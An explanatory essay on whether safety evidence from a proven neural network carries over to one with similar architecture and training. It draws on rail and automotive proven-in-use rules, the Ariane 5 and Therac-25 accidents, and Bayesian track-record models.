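# Transferring a safety argument from a proven system to a new neural network: what similar architecture and training can justify

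## Safety cases, trained networks and the argument from similarity

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power have long written safety cases, and researchers now propose them for artificial intelligence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers their use for the most capable general-purpose models. Much of the evidence for a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, comes from testing and use in service, which both take time. A developer whose earlier network is certified or has years of safe use therefore has a motive to reuse its evidence for a new network with a similar architecture and training process. The earlier network is called the reference system, and the developer makes a similarity argument by reasoning that the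 new system is safe because it resembles a reference system that is safe.

*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) reports that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate software failure rates of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. Aviation's most critical software corresponds to 10⁻⁹ per flying hour, and the paper cites an estimate that demonstrating such a rate by testing would take 114,155 years. Evidence from older systems seems able to make up part of the difference.

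### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common breakdown of a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is whatever establishes the facts, such as test results or field records. An argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence.

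*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) several times uses the example of a network that looks for cancer in X-ray images. In a safety case for such a network, the claim might be that it is acceptably safe for screening images from two named types of X-ray machine, in clinics where a doctor reviews every result. The evidence might be its true and false positive rates on images not used in training. The argument would be that these rates meet limits chosen in light of human experts' performance and how closely the doctor checks the results, and that the test images are representative of the clinics' own.

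Without the doctor, or with a third type of machine, the test results would be as accurate as before but would no longer support the claim. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to define the allowable machines because performance can vary between device types, and even between configurations of one device.

A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, so the burden of proof is on the developer. A developer who argues from similarity has to show that the new network resembles the proven system closely enough, even if no critic has found a difference that breaks the argument.

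### What fixes a network's behaviour

A network's architecture is the layout of its layers and connections before training. Its weights are the numbers learned in training that, together with the architecture, determine what the network does. To train the network, the developer supplies training data, settings (how many passes to make over the data, how large a correction to make after each error) and a random seed, a number that determines chance elements such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The training process consists of the data, code, settings and order of steps.

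Two networks can therefore have the same architecture, data and settings but different seeds, and so different weights. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran each of 186 experiments with 100 seeds and got a distribution of results rather than a single value. Even reusing the seed may not reproduce the same weights. *The FID Lottery* (2026) retrained a generative model 24 times from one seed, and the final weights typically differed by 5 to 6 per cent of their norm (their overall size) because parallel processors add numbers in varying order.

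A piece of mathematics shows which part of a network's reliability a shared architecture can vouch for. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, measure safety by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. For a network N that classifies inputs, this equals

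G(N) = the sum, over all inputs x, of O(x) × (1 if N is wrong on x, otherwise 0)

where O(x) is the probability that input x turns up in operation. They then split the total:

G(N) = estimation error + approximation error + Bayes error

The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can achieve. It can be above zero, for instance because two experts would label the same image differently. Approximation error is the difference between the Bayes error and the error of the best network the architecture can represent. Estimation error is the difference between that network's error and the error of the network that training produced.

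Two networks with the same architecture, doing the same job in the same conditions, share the same Bayes error and approximation error, but their estimation errors can differ. A similar training process makes a similar estimation error more likely. How much more likely is an empirical question, and it is the one that matters for safety. The formula also includes O(x), so moving an unchanged network to a place with different inputs can change its failure probability. Because G(N) is only a total, two networks with the same G(N) can fail on quite different inputs, some far more dangerous than others.

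### The similarity argument, premise by premise

Philosophers have a standard form for arguments of this sort, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out: one thing resembles another in certain known respects, the other has some further feature, so the first has it too. As it stands the conclusion does not follow with certainty. An extra premise makes it follow. With Y for the reference system and X for the new one:

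1. Y is safe.
2. X resembles Y in the relevant respects.
3. Those respects determine safety.
4. Therefore X is safe.

Most disputes concern the third premise. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, the computer scientists Davies and Russell called such a premise a determination rule and gave the example of two used 1982 Mustangs with the same engine and trim. If one is worth about $3,500, the other very probably is too, but we can't infer the colour of one from the colour of the other. The price inference is good because we already know that make, model, year and condition determine price but not colour. The amount of similarity can't explain the difference, since the cars are equally similar in both inferences. In symbols, F determines G if F(x) = F(y) implies G(x) = G(y) for any x and y. Someone can know that such a rule holds without knowing which price goes with which car, so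 they still need the first car's price to infer the second's.

Whether two systems that share features F must also share safety depends on what F includes. If F covers the weights, the surrounding equipment and the operating conditions, the rule that one system is safe if the other is holds almost trivially. If F covers only architecture and training process, the strict rule is false, because a different random seed can change the result. A statistical version can still hold, in which networks from this process are usually safe. Supporting that claim requires stating how often they are safe and in what sample, and a single reference system is a sample of one.

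Every choice of F involves a trade-off. A longer list of relevant respects makes it easier to defend the claim that they determine safety, but harder to show that X matches Y on all of them. If the list includes the weights, the determination rule is secure, but no newly trained network will match on every respect.

The Stanford entry raises the more general objection that a determination rule makes the argument valid, but establishing the rule is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. Its example is testing drugs on animals, where researchers do not know every attribute that matters and test partly to catch reactions that theory did not anticipate. Neural networks seem more like drugs than used cars in this respect. But the entry also says that an analogy is more plausible when its conclusion is weaker, which helps the developer. The developer may be able to defend "X deserves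 a supervised trial" even if objections defeat "X is safe".

### The hospital example

Lee and colleagues give a short example of this reasoning. Hospitals have used an AI diagnostic tool safely for two years. Its successor has a new interface but keeps the same architecture, data validation pipeline (the checks on the data) and main safety features, so the developer infers by analogy that the successor is safe. Lee and colleagues do not specify whether the two tools use the same weights. If they do, the network is unchanged and only the interface is new, but if the developer has retrained the network, the change goes far beyond the interface.

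Lee and colleagues classify arguments by function and, separately, by kind of reasoning: deductive, inductive, abductive (reasoning to the best explanation), statistical or analogical. They call "X is similar to Y, which is safe, therefore X is safe" a comparison-based argument, place it in the comparative family and pair it with analogical reasoning. The same family includes the plain comparative argument, for example that a system's misclassification rate is no higher than a human baseline at 95 per cent confidence. The names are easy to confuse, but the difference is large, because a comparative argument includes measurements of the new system and a comparison-based one can be made without any.

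They consider analogy useful mainly at the start, before a new system has enough data of its own, and they warn that analogies "degrade as systems diverge in architecture or context". Whoever makes the argument has to justify the conditions of similarity.

Their review of 112 studies also found that claims of the form "no worse than the baseline" were often made without stating how well the baseline itself had been assured or what numerical threshold counted as "no worse". This finding concerns published research, so it does not show that regulators accept such claims. But it bears on the premise that Y is safe, which people tend to grant without discussion. Two years of use in hospitals is strong evidence for that premise if somebody was recording missed diagnoses, but rather weak evidence otherwise.

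### Four kinds of new system

The word "similar" is used for several situations, and what the new system shares with the old one differs a good deal between them. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) mainly distinguish changes to the system (an update, retraining, new hardware) from changes to its surroundings (another city, another season).

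In the mildest case, the network keeps the same weights and only its operating conditions change, meaning its places, users, inputs and equipment. Even this can matter. Hawkins and colleagues mention networks that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care, which are highly sensitive to admission criteria that vary from hospital to hospital. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use illustrative numbers to show how much to discount earlier evidence when an unchanged self-driving vehicle goes from winter to summer in one city. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones.

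To fine-tune a network, the developer starts from the reference system's weights and trains further on new data. The new network may keep much of the reference system's behaviour, but Lee and colleagues count fine-tuning among the things that shift a model's risk profile, so the developer has to find out which behaviour it kept.

When a developer retrains a network by the same process, perhaps on refreshed data, all the weights are new. The similarity argument is most tempting here, because the descriptions of the two networks are almost identical.

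A new generation of model changes the architecture, the data and usually the scale, so it shares only a developer and a family of methods with its predecessors. Lee and colleagues describe an updated language model that meets or exceeds the safety benchmarks of its two predecessors, each of which has been in safe use for over a year. The inference that the new model is also safe relies heavily on the benchmark results, but those tests were designed around older models. Lee and colleagues point out that new capabilities can emerge with scale without appearing in any specification.

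### What might carry over

The structure of the argument transfers most easily. Hawkins and colleagues publish reusable argument patterns that list the claims a developer must support at each stage from requirements to deployment. Reusing a pattern is low-risk because the pattern specifies only what the developer has to show.

Process evidence concerns how systems are built, including how earlier products of the same process performed. Product evidence, such as test results or a service record, concerns one particular system. Habli and colleagues argue that a good process does not necessarily yield a good product. They quote a 2001 assessment by the safety engineer John McDermid that the evidence did not support the assumption that more demanding processes produce software with lower failure rates, though McDermid did not regard that as conclusive. Zhao and colleagues use process evidence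 more modestly, to set the prior, which is what an assessor believes before seeing how the trained network performs. The assessor then uses Bayes' theorem to update the prior with the network's own operating data, and the updated belief is called the posterior.

Product evidence is the most valuable of the three and the hardest to transfer. Zhao and colleagues note that the usual calculation assumes a constant failure probability, which means a frozen system in an unchanging environment. Once the weights change, the old service record describes a different system, but it is still useful as process evidence, as one observation of what this process can produce. Test results for parts that the change didn't touch may still be valid, though *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026), a replay of 714 public data pipelines, concludes that reusing them is safe only to the extent that the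 developer has listed everything each result depended on.

Developers, regulators and researchers can take four broad positions. They can rely on the reference system, as under "proven in use" rules, which allow a component to be accepted because it has a long, recorded history of service without changes. They can rely on the developer's track record, because a process that has produced safe systems before will probably do so again. They can assure every newly trained network afresh, because networks of the same design can differ widely between seeds, as those in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) do. Or they can re-assure only what changed, using change impact analysis to trace which claims and evidence a change could invalidate. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) addresses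 this problem for retrained networks.

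## The case for relying on a proven reference system

Engineers who favour relying on a reference system usually argue that years of service are the best evidence anyone gets about a complicated machine, because service exposes faults that analysis misses. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The developer had tried to avoid such a dependency, and the program used no library known to rely on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. A fleet in daily use meets many combinations of circumstances that no analyst would think to try. But service can reveal faults only in the circumstances the fleet meets. If this program had never been near a jammer, ten years of faultless service would not have revealed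 its dependence on GPS.

Comparison also saves engineers from stating an absolute level of acceptable risk, which is hard to do. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) looked at how reliably a driverless train has to spot obstacles and found that published analyses partly disagree. One set of objectives runs from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3, on a four-level scale where 4 is the most demanding. Another project chose a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand. If the public already accepts a comparable system, a developer can instead aim to make the new system at least as safe as that one.

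STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, goes further. Its guide for metros, trams and similar systems, *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), advises against justifying the safety of a whole transport system by numbers alone, because too many complex factors are involved.

### The European rail method

European rail law has the most explicit version of the reference-system method. Under Regulation 402/2013 (European Union, 2013), anyone who proposes a change to the railway can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. The proposer chooses which method to use, and the independent assessor may not impose one.

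The comparison goes hazard by hazard, so a reference system may cover all of a new system's hazards or just one. It has to meet four conditions:

1. It has already proved in use that its safety level is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval in the country where the change is to happen.
2. It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
3. It works under similar operational conditions.
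4. It works under similar environmental conditions.

The second half of the first condition, that the authorities would still approve the system today, is easy to overlook. It can rule out a signalling system from the 1980s despite decades of safe service.

When a reference system meets all four conditions, the risks from the hazards it covers are considered acceptable. The proposer need not estimate them again, and can limit hazard identification to checking that the reference is relevant and finding where the new system deviates from it. The proposer derives safety requirements from the reference system's safety analyses or safety records, enters them in a hazard record, and then has to show that the new system fulfils them. Where the new system deviates, the proposer must demonstrate at least the same level of safety, using another reference system or one of the other two methods. If that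 fails, the new system needs additional safety measures.

Suppose a railway has a proven obstacle detector, and its supplier replaces the neural network inside with one retrained from scratch on the same data. The old detector meets all four conditions for a good reference. Both versions turn camera images into warnings, and they have the same interfaces and run on the same line in the same weather. None of the four conditions concerns how the system works inside, so the retrained network would pass if they were the only test.

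The rest of the method is stricter. If the old detector's record supports a requirement to recognise people on the track at a certain distance, the supplier has to show that the new network meets it, and can't use the old network's results as proof. An assessor could also reasonably treat new weights as a deviation, which would oblige the supplier to demonstrate equal safety by some other route. So the reference system supplies the list of things to demonstrate and the level to reach, but the evidence has to come from the new network. The list is still useful because it draws on years of service and includes hazards that someone starting from scratch might miss.

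Such a list is useful only if the requirements are specific enough to test. Thomas and Conrad describe a proposal to divide a learned system's operating conditions into many small slices, each with its own requirement, training data and tests. A supplier could then compare the new network with the old one slice by slice, and might find that the new one is better in fog but worse at dusk.

The regulation has a second rule for a system that assessors have already accepted. Another assessment body may not question the earlier assessment if the proposer shows that the functional, operational and environmental conditions are the same and that equivalent criteria for accepting risk applied. This rule requires the same system under the same conditions, whereas the reference-system method requires only similar ones. The stricter requirement makes sense because nobody has to demonstrate anything new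 about the system itself.

### "Globally at least as good"

A 2017 French decree requires anyone who builds or modifies a guided transport system, such as a metro or tramway, to keep its overall safety at least equivalent to the existing level or to that of comparable systems. The comparison must account for progress in good practice and for experience in service. Engineers call this principle GAME, from the French for "globally at least equivalent".

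"Globally" means that a structural weakness in one place can be offset by a strength elsewhere, or by a special maintenance or operating rule. STRMTG sets two limits on this. A developer may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as hitting a pedestrian. The developer also may not count the safety gained when passengers switch from the roads to the new line. Road travel is dangerous enough that counting this gain would steadily lower the standard for new systems.

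STRMTG's conditions for a reference system are more concrete than the European ones. The system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. It must also be the same kind of system as the new one (a metro for a metro, a tram for a tram), with some allowance for shared functions. The developer must know the reference system's configuration and limits of use thoroughly, list every difference between it and the new system, and justify the claim that the list is complete. Each difference then needs its own evaluation.

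A complete list of differences would be the hardest condition for a retrained network to meet. Every weight has changed, and although a computer can list the old and new values, nobody could evaluate them one by one, because a single weight has no safety function of its own. Thomas and Conrad note that it is practically impossible to trace the values of a network's parameters to particular requirements. A more useful list would give the situations in which the two networks behave differently, but a moving camera can produce far too many different images for anyone to establish that such a list is complete.

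There may be a way round this. STRMTG points out that the decree requires a comparison of safety levels, and not only of the systems. A developer could therefore test both networks on the same cases and show that the new one does no worse. This is a good argument, but it relies on measured comparison, which Lee and colleagues distinguish from inference by resemblance.

French officials have applied the principle to self-driving vehicles. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) covers automated road transport for passengers and goods on set routes or in set zones. The reference must normally be another automated road system, and the developer must show for every difference that safety has not regressed. Even if only one component changes, the demonstration has to cover the whole system. According to the guide, the idea of a comparable route has little meaning because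 traffic, speeds and the mix of road users vary from street to street, so every new route needs its own safety analysis, however well the vehicles have done elsewhere.

Under the 2025 guide, the developer must carry out a detailed risk analysis when a system contains innovative functions and no acceptable reference exists. STRMTG expects that as the technology matures, developers will build systems from standard parts that already have safety demonstrations, at least for given conditions of use. The first system of a kind therefore needs a full analysis that later ones can draw on, which is roughly what defenders of reference systems want.

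### Proven in use

Industrial standards apply the same idea to components. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the shutdown system of a chemical plant. It allows a component that nobody developed to the standard to qualify as proven in use. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) describes the requirements as "very demanding". The plant's operator needs, at a minimum:

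- a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones
- evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable
- recorded hours of use
- evidence of the manufacturer's quality and configuration management
- records of every firmware revision.

According to Omron, a maker of automation equipment, a developer must also do analysis and testing if the new conditions of use differ in any way from the earlier ones.

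How many hours are enough follows from a short calculation. Suppose a program fails with probability p each time it has to act, independently of what happened before. The chance that it gets through N demands without failing is (1 − p)ᴺ. An assessor who wants confidence C that the true failure probability is below p needs N large enough to bring that chance down to 1 − C. For small p this gives

N ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

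The numerator is about 3.0 for 95 per cent confidence and 4.6 for 99 per cent. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the results. Showing a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand takes 30,000 demands without failure at 95 per cent confidence and 46,000 at 99 per cent. For a function that runs continuously, the same formula applies with hours in place of demands, so showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour takes 300 million failure-free hours at 95 per cent confidence.

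By this measure, the French two-year minimum is a weak requirement. One vehicle running day and night for two years would accumulate about 17,500 hours. If it had no failures, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than about once in 5,800 hours. A large fleet would accumulate far more hours in the same two years, so the number of vehicles matters as much as the length of service.

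The proven in use clause of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles (Part 8, clause 14), applies to products whose definition and conditions of use are identical or nearly identical to those of a product already in the field. For ASIL D, the most demanding of the standard's four levels, it requires about 1.2 billion hours of service without an observed safety incident. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, remarks that the standard gives little justification for its numbers. The formula reproduces this one, however. With p at 10⁻⁹ per hour and a confidence of only 70 per cent, −ln(0.3) is 1.2 and N is 1.2 billion. A million cars driven for 400 hours a year each would accumulate those hours in three years, so a mass-market carmaker can meet the criterion, but a train builder probably can't.

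If the developer changes the component, clause 14 of ISO 26262 requires them to analyze whether the old evidence still holds. The standard counts new calibration data (the adjustable numbers in a controller) as a modification when it affects how the component behaves. A network's weights are also adjustable numbers, so retraining would be a very large modification by this test.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, applied these rules to learned components. They compared five ways of bringing such components into line with functional safety standards, and proven in use tied for the best overall score on cost and difficulty. But they read the standards as requiring exactly the same software binary, the same processor chip and a long usage record (a year or more under IEC 61508). They list re-tests and reassessments as the work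 needed after retraining under the other methods, but for proven in use they write "relearning is not allowed".

So the answer for a retrained network under these two standards is no, or very nearly. A *frozen* network does rather better than one might expect. The formula assumes that a program's output depends only on its present input and not on anything left over from earlier. Ladkin and Littlewood doubt that an operating system can meet this condition in practice, because its state builds up from the moment it starts. A network that classifies single images, with fixed weights, meets it almost by construction. (A network that follows objects through a video does not, unless something resets its memory at regular points.)

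Two other conditions are harder for a frozen network to meet. The first is perfect failure detection, which means that the record must include every failure, even those that other events masked. For a network that reads X-rays, it must include every missed tumour, even in patients who never came back. The second, which Ladkin and Littlewood insist on, is that the future distribution of inputs must be identical to the past one, not just similar. They give the example of a program with a maintenance mode in which it no longer performs its safety function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the program's service record contains no such combination. A new user whose inputs match the record except that they include this combination will see the program fail repeatedly.

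Almost no software used in the open world could meet that standard if it were taken literally. They report that some developers still want simply to enter the number of operating hours they have collected and read off a safety level. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a technical specification on reused software, restricts proven-in-use claims to SIL 1 and SIL 2, and warns that such claims can be difficult to demonstrate when the inputs are analogue data. Much of a perception network's input starts as analogue signals from sensors.

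Aviation relies less on service history. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, lets an applicant use a product's service history as an alternative way to meet some of the standard's objectives, if the certification authority agrees. The applicant has to show that the software was under configuration control throughout, that people reported problems reliably, and that the earlier use is relevant to the new one. Uncontrolled changes to the executable code during the service period can invalidate the history, and a different operating environment calls for additional verification. An applicant with a retrained network could still submit the old network's history, but would have to analyse how retraining affected its relevance. The authority would presumably want that analysis to include tests of the new network.

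All three standards thus tie a record to the item it came from. None of them gives partial credit for resemblance, such as half credit for a network with the same architecture and training process, although statisticians have ways to calculate something similar. Medical device regulators, however, accept comparison with an older product on looser terms.

### Guidance for learned components

The committees behind these standards wrote them for conventional software, and guidance for learned components is still incomplete. In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. The certification company Nemko describes it as informative rather than mandatory and as a foundation for a coming specification, TS 22440. The part of that specification with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee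 draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

The automotive industry has moved faster. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends the existing vehicle standards to cover inadequate outputs from AI components, as well as design errors and hardware faults. In aviation, Thomas and Conrad reported at the start of 2025 that the planned process standard for AI, ED-324, had missed its publication date. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning is based on "learning assurance", meaning evidence about a model's data, training and verification. An applicant who follows that approach must produce this evidence for the new model, whatever the old one's record. Railway standards are the least developed. The software standard EN 50716 mentions artificial intelligence but has no guidance on when or how a developer may use it.

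Engineers working on driverless main-line trains can't find a good reference system. Driverless metros have run for decades, but Thomas and Conrad consider them not comparable enough, because metros run in a protected environment and a main-line train has to deal with whatever gets onto the track. Only selected safety objectives carry over. In the terms of the European regulation, the metros fail on operating conditions, and probably on functions too, since a metro behind barriers has less need to recognise animals on the track.

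Some in the industry therefore propose the human driver as the reference system. This is attractive because the public already accepts human drivers, but nobody agrees on how good they are. A simple assumption of one error per thousand hours would set comparatively demanding objectives for the machine. Other research has found that drivers have little chance of seeing an obstacle and braking in time, and can avoid only 30 per cent of collisions even in good visibility. A machine held to that standard would have a much easier task. Using a reference system was meant to spare engineers an argument about absolute risk, but here they must still argue about how to measure the reference.

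A driver also can't support a similarity argument the way a metro can, because a camera network plainly doesn't resemble a driver. The driver supplies a target, but all the evidence that the network meets it has to come from elsewhere.

### Ariane 5 and Therac-25

Critics of reuse nearly always cite two accidents. The first is the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight, flight 501, on 4 June 1996. Much of the software in its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement, came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the software tried to convert a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. The number was too large, and the active unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then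 interpreted diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limit, and the rocket broke up and destroyed itself.

The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to a reasonable decision made for the older rocket. Seven variables in that code were at risk of overflowing. To save computing capacity, the engineers protected only four, because on Ariane 4 the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Ariane 5 flies a different early trajectory, on which horizontal velocity builds up about five times as fast. The calculation that failed did nothing useful after lift-off on Ariane 5, but it was still running because it had once been needed on Ariane 4 and the engineers preferred not to change software that worked.

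The reuse violated the European regulation's requirement on operational conditions. In Ladkin and Littlewood's terms, the distribution of inputs had changed. The board also found that the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the inertial system's specification, and that full-system ground tests had used a simulation in place of the real units, partly because the project regarded those units as already qualified. A ground test with the new trajectory would have exposed the fault. The project had treated the service record as evidence that the software would work in conditions it had never met, and the record also made that test seem unnecessary.

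The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and some of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993. The machine's predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent hardware circuits that stopped the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. The manufacturer did not duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software for safety, including routines from the Therac-20. When an operator corrected the treatment settings within about eight seconds, one fault left parts of the machine set for the earlier treatment while the screen showed the corrected one.

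After the Therac-25 accidents, a user found the same software fault in the older Therac-20. There it had blown fuses but injured nobody, because hardware circuits cut in. The Therac-20's good record therefore depended on its software and hardware together, and it would have been wrong to credit the software alone. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis had assumed that testing and field use had already reduced programming errors, and it excluded any remaining software errors.

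This reuse broke the condition on functions and interfaces. The software now had to prevent overdoses without the circuits that had caught its mistakes. The reuse also fails Ladkin and Littlewood's requirement to count masked failures, since each blown fuse was a software failure that nobody had recorded as one. The European regulation would require the proposer to include interacting systems and existing safety measures in the system definition, which should have shown that one machine had interlocks the other lacked.

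Defenders of reference systems reply that both accidents support their case, because the rules, properly applied, forbid such reuse. Anyone who had compared the trajectories of the two rockets, or listed the safety measures of the two radiotherapy machines, would have had to stop and produce new evidence. They blame the accidents on people skipping steps the method requires, rather than on the method itself.

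The reply is right about what the rules require, but less convincing on how people would come to apply them properly. The Ariane 5 engineers knew that the new rocket flew differently, yet they did not connect this with an unprotected variable, and the board found no justification in the source code for leaving it unprotected. Judging whether two systems have "similar operational conditions" requires knowing which conditions the old system implicitly relied on, and a clean service record can't reveal these because nothing has gone wrong yet. A requirement to list *all* differences therefore helps only people who can recognise a relevant one.

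The two accidents also bear on neural networks less directly than critics tend to assume. In both, the reused software stayed largely the same while its surroundings changed, so they show the risk of moving a frozen network to a new hospital or railway line. Retraining does the opposite, replacing the software while the surroundings may stay the same. Here the defenders' own reply creates a difficulty, because if the rules are strict enough to have stopped Ariane 5 and the Therac-25, they are also strict enough to stop a developer from claiming a retrained network as proven in use. A developer who wants credit for the old network's record has to argue for it on other grounds, most obviously that the same people, using the same methods, got it right last time.

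## The case for relying on a developer's track record

A developer who argues from a track record makes a claim about a team and its methods, and only indirectly about the new network. The argument is that the team has built similar systems before and they have run for years without a dangerous failure, so the new one will probably be safe too. People often accept such reasoning. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of passengers who trust a new type of Airbus or Boeing because the earlier types have excellent safety records.

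Unlike a proven in use claim, this argument still applies after retraining, because the old network's record is evidence about the people and methods behind both networks. It is hard to know how much weight to give that evidence. Developers had long made the argument informally, and Zhao and colleagues believed that their 2018 model was the first to express it mathematically in support of a numerical claim. They had safety systems for nuclear reactors in mind.

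### The probability of perfection

Their model is about the probability that a system is "perfect", meaning that it will never fail however long it operates. An assessor can give this probability without being certain that the system is perfect.

A record of careful work is better evidence that a system has no faults than that it fails once in 100,000 demands, even though having no faults is the stronger property. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) explain why in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. Engineers have no scientific basis for inferring a particular failure rate from the use of good development methods. But inspection, proof and careful design are meant to leave no faults at all, and engineers sometimes achieve this with simple software.

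A claim that a system is perfect also holds for any length of service. Suppose an operator wants 99 per cent confidence that a reactor's shutdown system will never fail in its lifetime. If the system will face 100 demands, its probability of failure on demand has to be about 10⁻⁴ or lower. If it will face 10,000, the probability has to be about 10⁻⁶ or lower. An operator who is 99 per cent confident that the system is perfect doesn't have to show that it meets either figure.

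### Drawing systems from a process

Zhao and colleagues treat building a system as drawing a program at random from all the programs that a given development process could produce for a given kind of problem.

The lottery has two levels. Each system that the process produces gets its own failure probability, p, from a distribution f that describes the process. The system then fails each demand independently with probability p. The process is consistent if f is narrow, and good if most of f lies close to zero. Nobody can observe f or p directly, so an assessor has to infer f from how many demands each past system received and how many it failed.

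In the simplest version there are only two kinds of system. With probability t the process produces a perfect one, and otherwise it produces one that fails each demand with probability q. A system gets through n demands either because it is perfect or because it is imperfect and lucky. If k systems each get through n demands, the likelihood of that record is

L(t) = [t + (1 − q)ⁿ(1 − t)]ᵏ

An assessor with a complete prior distribution for t could now apply Bayes' theorem. But hardly anyone could defend a complete prior for something so abstract, so Zhao and colleagues ask for only two levels of t, y₁ and a higher one y₂, and the assessor's doubts about them. Let a₁ be the prior doubt that t reaches y₁, and a₁ + a₂ the prior doubt that it reaches y₂. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. The authors find the one that leaves the assessor with the most doubt after the good record.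 For doubts about y₁, it puts probability a₁ just below y₁, a₂ at y₁ itself, and the rest at y₂. The posterior doubt that t reaches y₁ is then

L(y₁)a₁ / [L(y₁)(a₁ + a₂) + L(y₂)(1 − a₁ − a₂)]

No prior that fits the assessor's two statements gives a higher figure, which is why the authors call the result conservative.

In their calculation, the levels are 0.9 and 0.99, the prior doubts are 5 and 10 per cent, and an imperfect system fails one demand in a thousand. Ten past systems have each handled 10,000 demands without failure. An imperfect system would have a 0.0045 per cent chance of doing that, so L(t) is almost exactly t¹⁰, which is 0.349 at t = 0.9 and 0.904 at t = 0.99. The numerator is 0.349 × 0.05, or 0.0174, and the denominator is 0.349 × 0.1 + 0.904 × 0.9, or 0.849. The doubt that at least 90 per cent of the process's systems are perfect therefore falls from 5 per cent to 2.05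 per cent.

| Past systems (k) | Demands per system (n) | Failure probability of an imperfect system (q) | Doubt that t reaches 0.9 (5% before) | Doubt that t reaches 0.99 (10% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 2.05% | 7.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.05% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 2.05% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 4.96% | 9.96% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 2.9% | 7.9% |
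| 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.29% | 5.5% |

Going from ten systems to fifty makes a great difference to the doubt about 0.9. If any faults are fairly large, giving each of the ten systems a hundred times more demands makes almost no difference, because 10,000 demands would already have exposed nearly every imperfect system. But if an imperfect system fails once in a million demands, it has a 99 per cent chance of passing 10,000. The assessor then learns almost nothing from ten such records, so long service matters too.

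The doubt that the process makes perfect systems at least 99 per cent of the time falls much less, from 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent at best. With these priors it can never fall below a₂/(1 − a₁), also about 5.3 per cent, however many systems succeed, because a conservative assessor can always suppose that the true rate is very slightly below 99 per cent, which no record could distinguish from 99 per cent.

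Many developers, like the maker of the hospital diagnostic tool that Lee and colleagues describe, have only one proven system. With k = 1 and the values in the table's first row, the formula lowers the doubt about 0.9 from 5 per cent to 4.6 per cent.

The assessor needs both levels, because learning from a track record requires some prior opinion about how much better than the target the process might be. Someone who says only "I have a 5 per cent doubt that t reaches 0.9" has not ruled out a prior that puts 5 per cent probability just below 0.9 and 95 per cent exactly at 0.9. The record is equally likely at both values, so the assessor learns nothing from it, however long it is.

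### When good news raises doubt

The imperfect systems a real process produces don't all fail at the same known rate, so Zhao and colleagues let f take any shape above zero in the fuller version of their model. They show that this part of f affects what we can learn about t only through R, the probability that a new system is imperfect but still gets through n demands without failing. The likelihood of k spotless records is then (t + R)ᵏ.

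Because t and R appear only as a sum, we can't use the track record to estimate each one. Ten systems with no observed failures show that the process rarely produces visibly bad ones, but they could still have faults that nobody has found yet.

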